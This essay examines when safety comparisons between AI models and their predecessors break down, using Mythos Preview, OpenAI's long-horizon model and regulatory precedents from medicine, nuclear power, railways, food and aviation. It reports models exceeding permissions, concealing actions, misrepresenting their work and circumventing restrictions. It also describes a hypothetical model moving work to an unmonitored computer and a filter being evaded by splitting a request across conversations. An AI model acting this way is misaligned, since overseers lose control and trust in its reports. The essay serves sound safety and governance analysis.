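Mythos Preview soon tested both clauses. Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. The company announced the model and published its risk analysis 42 days later, on 7 April. It described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. By then, some outside partners had been using the model for several weeks.

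The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke the first clause. The system card cites the duty that applies to public deployment, although even in April only selected organisations had access to the model. The post argues that if giving access to more than 40 additional organisations counted as public deployment, giving the first partners access weeks earlier should have counted too.

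One reader replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use a model, which was not yet true of Mythos Preview. The passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier plan or copied from a previous card. Another reader rejected this defence and accused Anthropic of making ambiguous commitments and then retreating to the narrowest reading when challenged. The charge of a breach is plausible, because Anthropic's use of the clause suggests that a restricted release can trigger it. But the policy did not define "public deployment", so its wording does not settle whether there was a breach.

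The 30-day clause is even less clear. Anthropic judged the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to the post, it is unclear whether that increase was "significant". The 30 days also begin only when Anthropic determines that the model falls under the clause, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision. A company could take months to decide and still publish on time.

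Anthropic revised its approach to these updates in May. Under the July text, it compares a new model with all models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, even if only in a system card. This makes the baseline clearer, but Anthropic still decides whether the difference is significant, and the 30 days still start from that decision.

### Skills that nobody tested

Whether a capability looks new depends on what the tests cover. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* noted that Mythos Preview scored broadly like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on AISI's separate security tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system. A developer with only those results might have concluded that little was new. The difference was much clearer on the 32-step network, where the model had to combine many skills over a long period.

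The simulated company in that test has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. The predecessor's failure on this one network also doesn't establish that it would fail on every other.

A model can also fail a test of one skill because it lacks another. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial control systems. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary computer systems, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. The newer checkpoint completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that a notable jump in ability can happen without a new model release, so a developer who looks for new capabilities only at launch can miss one in a later version.

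A test can't show improvement once a model has reached the top score. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of security tasks, on all ten attempts at each. A stronger successor would get the same score. Its developer could truthfully report no improvement on the test, but that would not be evidence that the model lacked new capabilities.

### Ability that weak elicitation hides

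Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through better instructions, better tools or more computing time. If testers do it badly, they measure the limits of their setup instead of the model's. When they compare two models, this can make a capability look new when the older model already had it, or hide one that is new.

An old capability can look new if weak elicitation hid it in the earlier model. This happened in one of Anthropic's research tasks, where a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold, which looks like a new ability only when compared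 with the 190-fold result.

The opposite error, failing to draw out what the new model can do, is more dangerous because testers may then treat an unmatched scenario as impossible and leave it out of the assessment. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the models.

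A comparison can be unfair even when both models get the same setup. For its time-horizon estimates, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, where a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The limit makes results comparable over time, but AISI says that recent models benefit more than older ones from higher limits. The limit can therefore make the difference between a new model and an old one look smaller than it is. On the simulated company network, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit.

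In a better comparison, testers use the best setup they can find for each model. This requires more work on the predecessor too, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Anthropic had to repeat some tests of Opus 4.6 after finding that a software error had limited the model to a fifth of the text it could handle at once. If the developer tests the new model carefully but reuses old scores for its predecessor, some of the apparent gain may come from better testing.

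### Behaviour that appears only in long use

Some changes are hard to find with any short test. Anthropic was concerned enough about the early signs from Mythos Preview that it held a 24-hour review, a step it had not taken with earlier models, before giving the model to staff to use in its internal software tools. A small group ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including automated tests of the model's behaviour, attempts by security specialists to provoke dangerous actions, and a replay of a week of real requests from Anthropic's staff.

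The reviewers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. They found problems, including a tendency to misrepresent its own work, but the most concerning behaviour was discovered only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Early versions sometimes exceeded their permissions to complete a task and, in rare cases, tried to conceal what they had done.

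Anthropic gives several reasons why the review missed this. Its automated testing system struggled to simulate very long sessions, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and the short deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Anthropic also reports that attempts at concealment were rare, occurring in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. At a rate of 0.001%, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

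Comparing only the models' propensities would have wrongly suggested that Mythos Preview posed less risk than Opus 4.6. Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used seemed less risky in tests that isolated the models' tendencies and decisions. Anthropic attributes the model's higher overall risk to its greater abilities and the new uses they allow. Staff gave it more permissions and checked its work less often, so its rare mistakes could do more damage.

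OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Each action could look acceptable on its own even when the whole sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved.

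Earlier models therefore had a good record in such situations partly because they gave up. More tests designed for shorter tasks would not necessarily have revealed how a more persistent model would behave. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in each hour of work, the chance of at least one failure in 100 hours is about 10%, whether it works in one session or in a hundred. But OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so the hourly risk may rise as a session continues. A hundred one-hour tests would miss this.

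OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to retain instructions longer and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can interrupt it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The replay was a sensible check on known failures, but it could not show what the model might do in longer sessions or unfamiliar settings, so OpenAI kept monitoring the model.

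## Regulatory tests for when a comparison must end

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a new model differs so much from its predecessor that a comparison is no longer enough. Regulators in older industries have made similar decisions for decades, and some have written rules for when a comparison must end. The rules for US medical devices, US nuclear plants and European railways each depend on a different condition, and the EU's code of practice for AI models contains a fourth.

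### Medical devices and "different questions"

A company that wants to sell a new medical device in the United States usually compares it with an old one. To get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it files a notification under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and must try to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. According to Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of devices that need a review before sale take this route. The rest go through premarket approval or a variant of it. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) calls the 510(k) standard comparative, whereas a manufacturer seeking premarket approval must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

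The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is also the same, FDA can clear it. If the technology differs significantly, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one, and the device must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". FDA defines a different question as one that did not apply to the predicate but is a significant concern for the new device.

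FDA decides whether a device raises a different question before it evaluates performance data, so good test results cannot change that decision. If the only problem is insufficient data, the manufacturer can file again with more.

In one of FDA's examples, a new device for dissecting embryos uses electrical energy, for instance to power a laser, while the predicate works mechanically. Heat might damage the embryo, which was not a concern with the mechanical device, so the comparison ends. In another example, a knee implant has a coating that differs chemically from the predicate's. FDA considers whether the coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects how the implant attaches to bone. Both questions also applied to the old coating, so the comparison continues.

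FDA could have narrowed the compatibility question to whether this particular chemical harms tissue, which nobody had to ask about the old coating. The result therefore depends on how general the question is, just as the wording of a risk scenario can determine whether it is matched or unmatched.

A comparison can also end because the use has changed. FDA treats a change in what a device is for as a new intended use if it raises a safety issue that the predicate did not, or could make an existing one significantly worse. For example, after FDA cleared a surgical device for destroying heart tissue, its manufacturer proposed using it to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The device would affect the tissue in the same way, but the treatment requires a long, maze-like pattern of lesions, which increases the risk of damaging the heart's electrical conduction or nearby organs, so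 FDA required premarket approval. The agency also recommends paying particular attention to changes of setting, such as from hospital to home or from periodic to continuous monitoring.

Manufacturers cannot avoid these conditions by comparing a new device to one older device with the same use and another with the same technology but a different use. FDA rejects such a "split predicate".

FDA rarely rejects a device because its technology raises different questions, and only about 10% of its findings of non-equivalence are due to a new intended use. This may be because manufacturers of obviously novel devices choose another route from the start, or because FDA words its questions broadly. These figures do not show which explanation matters more. FDA's 1986 guidance, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, recognised that judging equivalence too narrowly would delay useful devices, while judging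 it too broadly would let devices with new risks reach the market without adequate control.

A device that fails the comparison automatically enters Class III, the most strictly regulated class. The manufacturer can then seek premarket approval, for which it must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. This involves weighing probable health benefits against probable risks, so there is no single numerical limit. For a lower-risk device, the manufacturer can instead file a De Novo request asking FDA to place the new type of device in a less strictly regulated class. Federal rules in the eCFR require the request to explain how the device differs from similar ones and summarise its risks and the measures that reduce them. If FDA grants the request, the new device can serve as a predicate for later comparisons.

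### The Institute of Medicine's objection

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. The institute's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) concluded that an assessment of substantial equivalence generally does not require evidence that a device is safe or effective. Many predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison, had never been reviewed for safety or effectiveness either, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The earliest predicates were devices on the market before the law took effect in May 1976. According to the Institute of Medicine, a 1990 act confirmed that manufacturers could also use later devices as predicates, so a chain of comparisons could lead back to a device that nobody had assessed.

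In the notation used earlier, FDA was checking whether R(X) ≤ R(Y) when nobody had established that R(Y) ≤ T. The committee concluded that FDA could not make the process a proper evaluation of safety while it kept this standard, according to MPO's *IOM Tells FDA to Scrap its 510(k) Review Program*. The Institute of Medicine recommended that FDA gather the information needed to design a replacement covering devices before and after they go on sale. But the committee did not believe there was a public-health crisis.

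Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device centre, replied that the agency should not eliminate the process but was open to proposals for improving it. FDA defended the process more fully in its 2014 guidance, though not in direct response to the report. It explained that it generally relies in part on its earlier finding of reasonable assurance of the predicate's safety and effectiveness, and that an equivalent device is subject to the same regulatory controls as its predicate. FDA later described the guidance as part of a decade of work to strengthen and modernise the programme.

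This answers some of the criticism, because the controls for a class of device reflect a judgement about its risks. But it does not help much where that judgement was weak or the controls are outdated. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *FDA action on a premarket notification* also prevents a device from serving as a predicate if FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, but not if its maker withdrew it voluntarily.

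### Nuclear plants and accidents "of a different type"

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, companies that run nuclear plants can make many changes to equipment and procedures without asking the commission first. The company compares the changed plant with the one described in its final safety analysis report, which sets out the accidents the plant's designers considered and how the plant would respond.

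The company needs a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of the rule's eight criteria. Four concern increases in known risks, such as a more than minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the report already evaluates. Two concern the possibility of new kinds of event, either an accident "of a different type" from any in the report or a malfunction of important safety equipment with a different result. The last two protect the limits for barriers that contain radioactive material and the methods used in the safety analysis.

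Replacing analogue controls with digital ones shows how the criteria differ. Suppose a plant has two cooling water pumps, each with its own analogue controller. The safety report covers the failure of one controller and the resulting loss of one pump. The company then installs two digital controllers that run the same software. Each may be more reliable than the one it replaces, but a single software fault could stop both pumps at once.

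If the report does not cover the loss of both pumps, the malfunction has a different result and the company needs an amendment, even if each controller has become much more reliable. If the report does cover that loss, the software fault is only a new cause of a known type of accident, but the company must still check whether it raises the accident's frequency more than minimally.

Read literally, "the possibility" of a different accident would cover almost any imaginable software fault. Industry guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which the commission has endorsed, limits the phrase to accidents about as likely as those in the safety report. In 2018, the commission's staff explained how a company could make some digital changes without an amendment. The company must show that a shared software failure is much less likely than the failures in the safety report, and about as unlikely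 as other shared failures that the report leaves out, such as maintenance errors. The staff did not intend this guidance for complete replacements of the systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency.

Even a test for new kinds of accident requires some estimate of likelihood. Making that estimate is practical for a pump controller, because engineers can inspect its design and it has few possible outputs. It would be much harder for an AI model, because nobody can list all the actions the model might take in a long session.

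When a change meets one of the criteria, the commission reviews it using the considerations that apply to an initial licence. The company must provide reasonable assurance that the plant can operate without endangering the public. The review focuses on the change and what it affects, so the company does not have to prove again that the whole plant is safe.

### Railways and reference systems

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 covers technical, operational and organisational changes to European railways. The proposer, such as a train operator or infrastructure manager, first decides whether a change that affects safety is "significant", unless a national rule already decides this. One criterion is novelty, which includes both what is innovative in the railway sector and what is new only to the organisation making the change. Other criteria include the worst credible outcome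 of a failure, the complexity of the change, and whether the proposer can monitor or reverse it.

The proposer must also consider recent changes that seemed insignificant on their own. This partly addresses the problem described earlier, in which n releases each add a small risk δ and together add nδ. An AI developer that adopted the same criterion would compare a new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that had a full assessment.

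Novelty alone does not end the comparison. It is one factor in deciding whether the proposer must carry out a full risk assessment. In that assessment, the proposer can address each hazard by relying on an established code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly.

A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. If the new system deviates from the reference system, the proposer must either show that the new one is at least as safe or add safety measures. If neither a reference system nor a code of practice covers a hazard, the proposer must estimate the hazard's risk explicitly.

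A comparison can end for one hazard and continue for others. If a new train has familiar brakes but an unprecedented control system, the proposer can compare the brakes with existing ones and assess the control system separately. Aircraft regulators do something similar when they write special conditions for a novel feature.

A 2015 amendment added numerical design targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs at most once per billion operating hours. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the limit is one failure per 10 million operating hours. These limits are absolute, but they apply to particular functions and not to the railway as a whole.

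Engineers can seldom confirm by direct observation that a system meets the stricter target. By the 3/t rule, 95% confidence would require about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation for one system. They instead calculate the system's failure rate from its components' failure rates and its redundancy.

This works best for random failures, such as a worn-out component. For systematic faults, including design and software errors, the regulation requires safety and quality processes suited to the target. Much of the harmful behaviour that worries AI developers is closer to a systematic fault, because copies of a model share their faults. Running a million copies for 3,000 hours each would produce the required 3 billion hours in about four months, but those hours would not be independent evidence. A developer could adopt the railways' figure of one in a billion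 and still be unable to show that a model meets it.

### The EU code for AI models

The EU's rule for ending a comparison is in Appendix 2.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets the three conditions described earlier, on scenarios, benchmark scores and other known differences. If the model fails any of them, the comparison must end.

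The developer makes a separate comparison for each systemic risk, such as cyber offence, weapons or loss of control. A model that can work alone for longer could therefore lose its status for loss of control but keep it for chemical weapons, if the added autonomy does not affect that risk.

A new capability defeats the first condition if the developer can reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario. But the developer writes the scenarios and chooses how detailed they are. If one scenario is just "the model escapes human control", it covers almost any new way for that to happen. Developers should interpret the code's terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and this counts against such a broad reading.

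Under the second condition, a rise on any relevant benchmark ends the comparison unless the rise is negligible or harmless. A new capability will often cause such a rise, even if the developer has not thought of a new scenario. But the condition covers "light-weight" benchmarks, and a test that takes several days to run is not light-weight. A capability that appears only in long sessions may therefore leave all of these scores unchanged.

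The third condition excludes a model if known differences in capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, or if there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher. Since the code lists autonomous operation and long-range planning among its sources of systemic risk, a developer that knows its model has improved at these would need a good reason to call the difference immaterial. The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

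Failing this test has different consequences from failing under the 510(k) process. Even if a model passes, the developer must conclude before release that the systemic risks are acceptable, although it can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Passing for a particular risk mainly reduces outside scrutiny, because the developer does not have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the usual six-monthly updates to its risk report.

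A model that fails loses these exemptions. Its developer must then show that the risks are acceptable under criteria the developer has set. These are normally a series of measurable capability tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. The criteria must include a safety margin, and the developer must justify them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. This standard is absolute in that it does not depend on the predecessor, but there is no common number like the railway target.

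The code's rules for choosing a reference model repeat part of the problem that the Institute of Medicine found. A model can qualify by completing a full assessment under the code or by having been on the market before the code appeared. An older model can thus serve as a reference without that assessment, much as devices from before 1976 could serve as predicates. However, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to meet all the requirements for the newer model.

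In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance from the AI Office. There appears to be no public guidance yet on what makes a scenario "materially different". Outsiders also cannot easily see how developers use the rule, because developers send their justifications to the AI Office and do not have to publish summaries for models that qualify.

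### Four tests of one model

Suppose a company uses an AI model to maintain its software. The model works for about an hour, then stops so a person can check its work. Its successor can work for four days without a check. The two models have the same tools and permissions, and they score the same on every benchmark that takes less than an hour.

Even if the new model makes no more mistakes per hour than the old one, each mistake may do more damage. If a mistake is equally likely at any point and the reviewer finds it only at the end, it goes uncorrected for an average of half an hour with the old model and 48 hours with the new one. By the time the reviewer finds a mistake, the new model may have built three days of other work on it. The new model could also do things that take longer than an hour, such as gradually moving its work to a computer that the company does not monitor.

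Under the 510(k) test, both models have the same general purpose, maintaining software. If the reviewer asks whether the model follows its instructions, the question applies to both and the comparison continues. A narrower question is whether it still follows them after three days without human contact, which nobody had to ask about the predecessor. FDA's treatment of the heart device supports asking the narrower question, because a longer and more complex use of the same tool raised new concerns there. The change from hourly checks to none also resembles the changes of setting that FDA singles out. The successor would probably fail the comparison, though a reviewer who worded the question broadly could miss the problem.

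Applying the nuclear rule to AI models would require a list of accidents already evaluated for the predecessor. AI companies have no approved list, but their published risk reports could serve as a rough substitute. If the list includes "the model deletes customer data", then a deletion on the third day is a known type of accident with a new cause, and the developer would have to check whether such deletions had become more frequent. Moving work to an unmonitored computer might count as a different type if nobody had evaluated it before.

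The criterion about malfunctions with a different result is more useful here. An error by the predecessor could cause at most an hour of bad work before a reviewer saw it, but an error by the successor may spread through four days of work. The rule also covers changes to procedures described in the safety report, so if the hourly check was one of these, removing it would need an evaluation even if the model had not changed.

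The railway test is the hardest to pass once a full assessment has begun. An hour of work followed by a check is a different operating condition from four days of unchecked work, so the predecessor is a poor reference for hazards that depend on supervision. It remains a reasonable one for other hazards, such as poor quality in short pieces of code. The test's weak point is its first step, where the proposer judges whether the change is significant. A company could call four days of work "the same task for longer", but the novelty of the change and the difficulty of monitoring it would count against that claim.

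The EU code's conditions give different results. The benchmark condition does not detect the change, because the scores are equal. The scenario condition detects it if the developer describes a scenario that requires several days of unsupervised work, but may not if the description is broader. The third condition should detect it, since the developer knows about the improvement and the code names autonomy as a source of risk. The developer could avoid this result only by arguing that the increase in risk was immaterial.

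| Test | What determines the result | How the change could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Whether the model raises questions that did not apply before | The reviewer words the questions broadly |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Whether new accident types or malfunction results are possible | The analyst classifies accidents only by their final outcome |
| Regulation 402/2013 | Whether a similar system covers each hazard under similar conditions | The proposer judges the change insignificant at the start |
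| EU code, benchmark scores | Whether any relevant score is higher | The benchmarks include only short tasks |
| EU code, scenarios and known differences | Whether the developer foresees a new scenario or a material increase in risk | The developer describes scenarios broadly or considers the increase immaterial |

It also matters who applies the test. The FDA decides before a device goes on sale. A nuclear company decides for itself, keeps a written evaluation for inspectors and reports a summary of its changes at least every two years. A railway proposer also decides for itself whether a change is significant, but if it is, an independent assessment body examines the risk assessment. An AI developer applies the EU code's conditions itself and must explain its reasoning in a report that normally reaches the AI Office by the time of release. Vague terms such as "material" give developers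 more room to keep a comparison going when they apply the test themselves.

These tests also differ in how much foresight they require. To ask the right question, list a new accident or write a new scenario, someone must have some idea of what might go wrong. OpenAI learned that its long-running model worked around restrictions only after staff had begun to use it, so a developer in that position might honestly have foreseen no new scenario. The railway condition on operating conditions requires less foresight, because a developer applying it would need to know only that people used to check the model every hour and would now check it every four days.

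## Assessing only what has changed

The European railway rules allow a comparison to end for one hazard and continue for others. An AI developer could likewise keep comparing a new model with its predecessor on matched risk scenarios, while assessing the new capability separately and in full. This would avoid repeating work on familiar risks without treating the predecessor's good record as evidence about harm the predecessor could not cause.

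A difference-only assessment has four steps. First, the developer lists every difference between the two models that could affect safety, including changes in capabilities, tools, permissions and safeguards. It then tests both models on everything else, to show that any increase in harm stays within a margin it chose beforehand. Next, it assesses each difference as if there were no predecessor, by describing the routes to harm, estimating the residual risk and comparing that risk with an absolute limit. Finally, it checks whether the differences have changed anything it had classed as equivalent.

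A developer could easily skip the last step, because by then it has tested both the old parts and the new ones. Suppose a new model can remember a user's earlier conversations and its predecessor could not. Both models use the same filter, which checks one conversation at a time for dangerous requests. The filter passes all its old tests, and memory seems harmless when assessed alone. But a user can now spread a dangerous request over ten innocent-looking conversations. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. With three differences and 40 old scenarios, the developer has to consider 120 pairings of a difference with a scenario, plus three pairs of differences, before it looks at larger combinations.

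### Genetically modified food

Food regulators developed a similar method in the 1990s for genetically modified crops. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommended comparing these foods with traditional ones that people had long eaten safely. Its *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* based this comparison on "substantial equivalence". *The concept of substantial equivalence in safety assessment of foods* (Schauzu, 2000) quotes a remark that the term came from the FDA's rules for medical devices.

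In 1996, experts convened by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) discussed three possible outcomes, restated in FAO/WHO's *Safety aspects of genetically modified foods of plant origin* (2000). A food could be substantially equivalent to its traditional counterpart, equivalent apart from defined differences, or not equivalent. Under the OECD's approach, regulators could treat an equivalent food like its counterpart, and they concentrated on the differences where these were defined. If a food was not equivalent, they assessed its own composition and properties, without presuming it was unsafe.

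The Flavr Savr tomato, which went on sale in the United States in 1994, would belong in the middle class. Field trials and chemical analysis showed that it matched its parent plant except for the traits its developers had introduced, and those traits were then studied further.

This method works best when scientists can isolate the difference and test it separately. To test a food additive, they normally give animals far more of it than people would eat, find the highest dose that does no harm, and divide by a safety factor of about 100. They cannot do this with potatoes, because eating too many would unbalance an animal's diet. Schauzu points out that a new protein may also make up less than 0.1% of the plant's total protein. Purifying that protein lets scientists give animals a much larger dose and makes the test more sensitive.

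FAO/WHO attached two conditions to this shortcut. The purified protein must be biochemically and functionally equivalent to the one the plant makes, and a detailed analysis of the plant must have found no significant changes other than the expected ones. Otherwise, scientists may have to test the whole food.

The second condition matters because a targeted change can have other effects. Researchers in one project reduced the protein glutelin in rice to improve it for brewing sake, and unintentionally increased another group of proteins, the prolamins. This didn't affect the brewing, but it could have changed the rice's nutritional value or caused allergies if people had eaten it. Standard measurements of total protein and amino acids would have missed the increase, which only a more specialised test revealed. In another project, soybeans modified to contain more of the nutrient lysine unexpectedly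 contained less oil. FAO/WHO concluded that even if each modified component was safe, scientists still had to determine the effect on the food's overall nutrient profile.

### The attack on substantial equivalence

Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticized substantial equivalence in *Nature* in October 1999. According to Schenkelaars Biotechnology Consultancy's *GM Food Crops and Application of Substantial Equivalence in the European Union* (2001), they objected that nobody had defined how different a modified food could be before it stopped being equivalent. They called the concept inherently anti-scientific because they thought its main purpose was to provide an excuse for not requiring toxicological tests. They wanted companies to run such tests and set acceptable daily intakes, as makers of food additives do, but conceded that the tests were slow, expensive and open to dispute.

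One of their examples was a soybean that Monsanto had modified to survive a weedkiller, which farmers would then spray on the growing crop. Radford (1999) reported in the *Guardian* that the critics argued the new gene and the spray together could have made the plant toxic. Testing the new protein alone would not have detected this, nor would a comparison using unsprayed beans.

Scientists reacted angrily and called the commentary flawed, according to Reuters (1999), and five of them protested in *Nature* the following week. The OECD replied that many traditional foods contain natural toxins and would do badly in the same tests, so it was unreasonable to hold only modified foods to an absolute standard of safety. FAO/WHO argued in 2000 that the comparison is the starting point of a safety assessment, used to identify differences for scientists to investigate, and that critics had mistaken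 it for the end point.

These replies are convincing about the limits of testing whole foods on animals, but weaker on how much difference to allow. In the European Union, a company could sell certain products made from modified crops, such as refined oils, after notifying the European Commission, provided the product was substantially equivalent to an existing one. Other products needed full authorisation. For products that needed only notification, establishing equivalence came much closer to completing the assessment than FAO/WHO suggested, yet Schenkelaars Biotechnology Consultancy found that in 2001 the EU still had no operational definition of equivalence.

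The consultancy describes a modified oilseed rape plant that differed significantly from its unmodified control in the level of a natural toxin. But the level varied more between locations than between modified and unmodified plants grown in the same place. The company attributed the differences to growing conditions rather than to the inserted genes. Reviewers asked how much variation regulators should accept and which variations might be dangerous, since a wide enough normal range can make almost any difference look normal.

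Regulators kept the comparison but made it more demanding. Expert meetings in 2000 recommended better field trials, agreed lists of nutrients and toxins to measure, and techniques for finding changes across a plant's whole chemistry, not only in known substances. According to a report published by FAO, an international task force on food standards also asked for expert advice on foods with no appropriate conventional counterpart, such as those made using modified micro-organisms.

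### The Boeing 787 battery

US aviation regulators also separate a new feature from the rest of a product. If a "novel or unusual" design feature makes the existing safety standards inadequate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for it under 14 CFR 21.16. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations. The rest of the aircraft has to meet the ordinary standards.

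In October 2007, the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. It had written its existing battery rules when airliners used lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries. Lithium-ion cells can overheat in different ways from those batteries, and they contain a flammable liquid. Among other things, the design had to prevent uncontrolled, self-sustaining increases in temperature or pressure and protect the aircraft from the heat of a short circuit.

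Boeing predicted in its safety assessment that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later a battery failure forced an All Nippon Airways 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. In February, the US National Transportation Safety Board compared the prediction with the fleet's record. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the predicted maximum. If the prediction had been correct, the chance of two or more such events in 100,000 hours would have been about one in 20,000.

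The NTSB's final report on the Boston fire, published in 2014, found that a short circuit inside one cell had made it overheat, and that the heat had spread to the other cells. Boeing had considered short circuits, and in one test its engineers drove a nail into a cell. The cell gave off smoke but did not catch fire, and Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire. The NTSB blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission when it certified the aircraft.

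The FAA had therefore recognised the right difference and required Boeing to control the right hazard. The failure came in the third step, when Boeing had to assess the new component without a long record of similar batteries on airliners. After regulators grounded the fleet, Boeing added more insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. The enclosure protects the aircraft even if the estimate of how often cells fail is wrong again. An AI developer that cannot reliably estimate the risk from a new capability has a similar reason to prefer safeguards that limit the damage over those that only make misuse less likely.

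### The Boeing 737 MAX

The process failed earlier with the 737 MAX. The FAA approved this aircraft as a change to the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. A manufacturer that changes an approved design generally has to meet current standards for the parts it changes and the areas they affect, but can often rely on older standards for the rest.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made its nose more likely to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a control function called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings activated it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in 2018 and another in Ethiopia in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

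The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined how the FAA had certified the flight controls. Their October 2019 report concluded that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete and integrated function. The documents were extensive but fragmented, which made it hard to judge whether the aircraft met the requirements. The reviewers thought that Boeing should have treated MCAS as new. Boeing had used a function of the same name on a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways.

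Automatic systems on earlier 737s moved the horizontal tail to keep the aircraft balanced, whereas MCAS moved it to change how the control column felt to the pilot. The reviewers believed that the FAA would probably have asked for a separate analysis if its technical staff had fully understood this difference. A list of new parts would not have been enough to reveal it, because MCAS used an existing part for a new purpose.

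MCAS also changed what happened when pilots pulled back on the control column. On earlier 737s, this stopped automatic systems from pushing the nose further down. MCAS had to bypass this protection, because pilots would already be pulling back in the manoeuvres it was designed for. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted activation and respond as they would to an older kind of fault. Pilots and their procedures were part of what Boeing was keeping, but the new function made the pilots' task harder.

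The review recommended evaluating every change at the level of the whole aircraft, including the combined effect of successive changes and how people would respond. This is essentially the last step of a difference-only assessment. The drawback is that assessors have to re-examine parts that the comparison was supposed to let them skip.

### A pattern for updated AI models

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer a reusable safety-case structure for AI systems that keep changing. The main claim of this "continuous-evolution pattern" is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". Updates include new tools as well as retrained models.

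To support the claim, the developer shows that it followed a formal procedure for making and, if necessary, reversing changes, and that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks. It monitors safety indicators while the model is in use and checks that they stay within limits it declared in advance. It also keeps an audit trail to show that someone reviewed and approved the revised safety case. The evidence must be dated and traceable to earlier versions, so that readers can tell which results belong to which model.

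Finding "no statistically significant degradation" from the old version does not show that the new version is equally safe. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 500 safety tests and the new one fails 17. The new version has 70% more failures, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, so it passes. The same results are compatible with an increase of up to about 3.4 percentage points in the failure rate. Running fewer tests would make it easier to pass.

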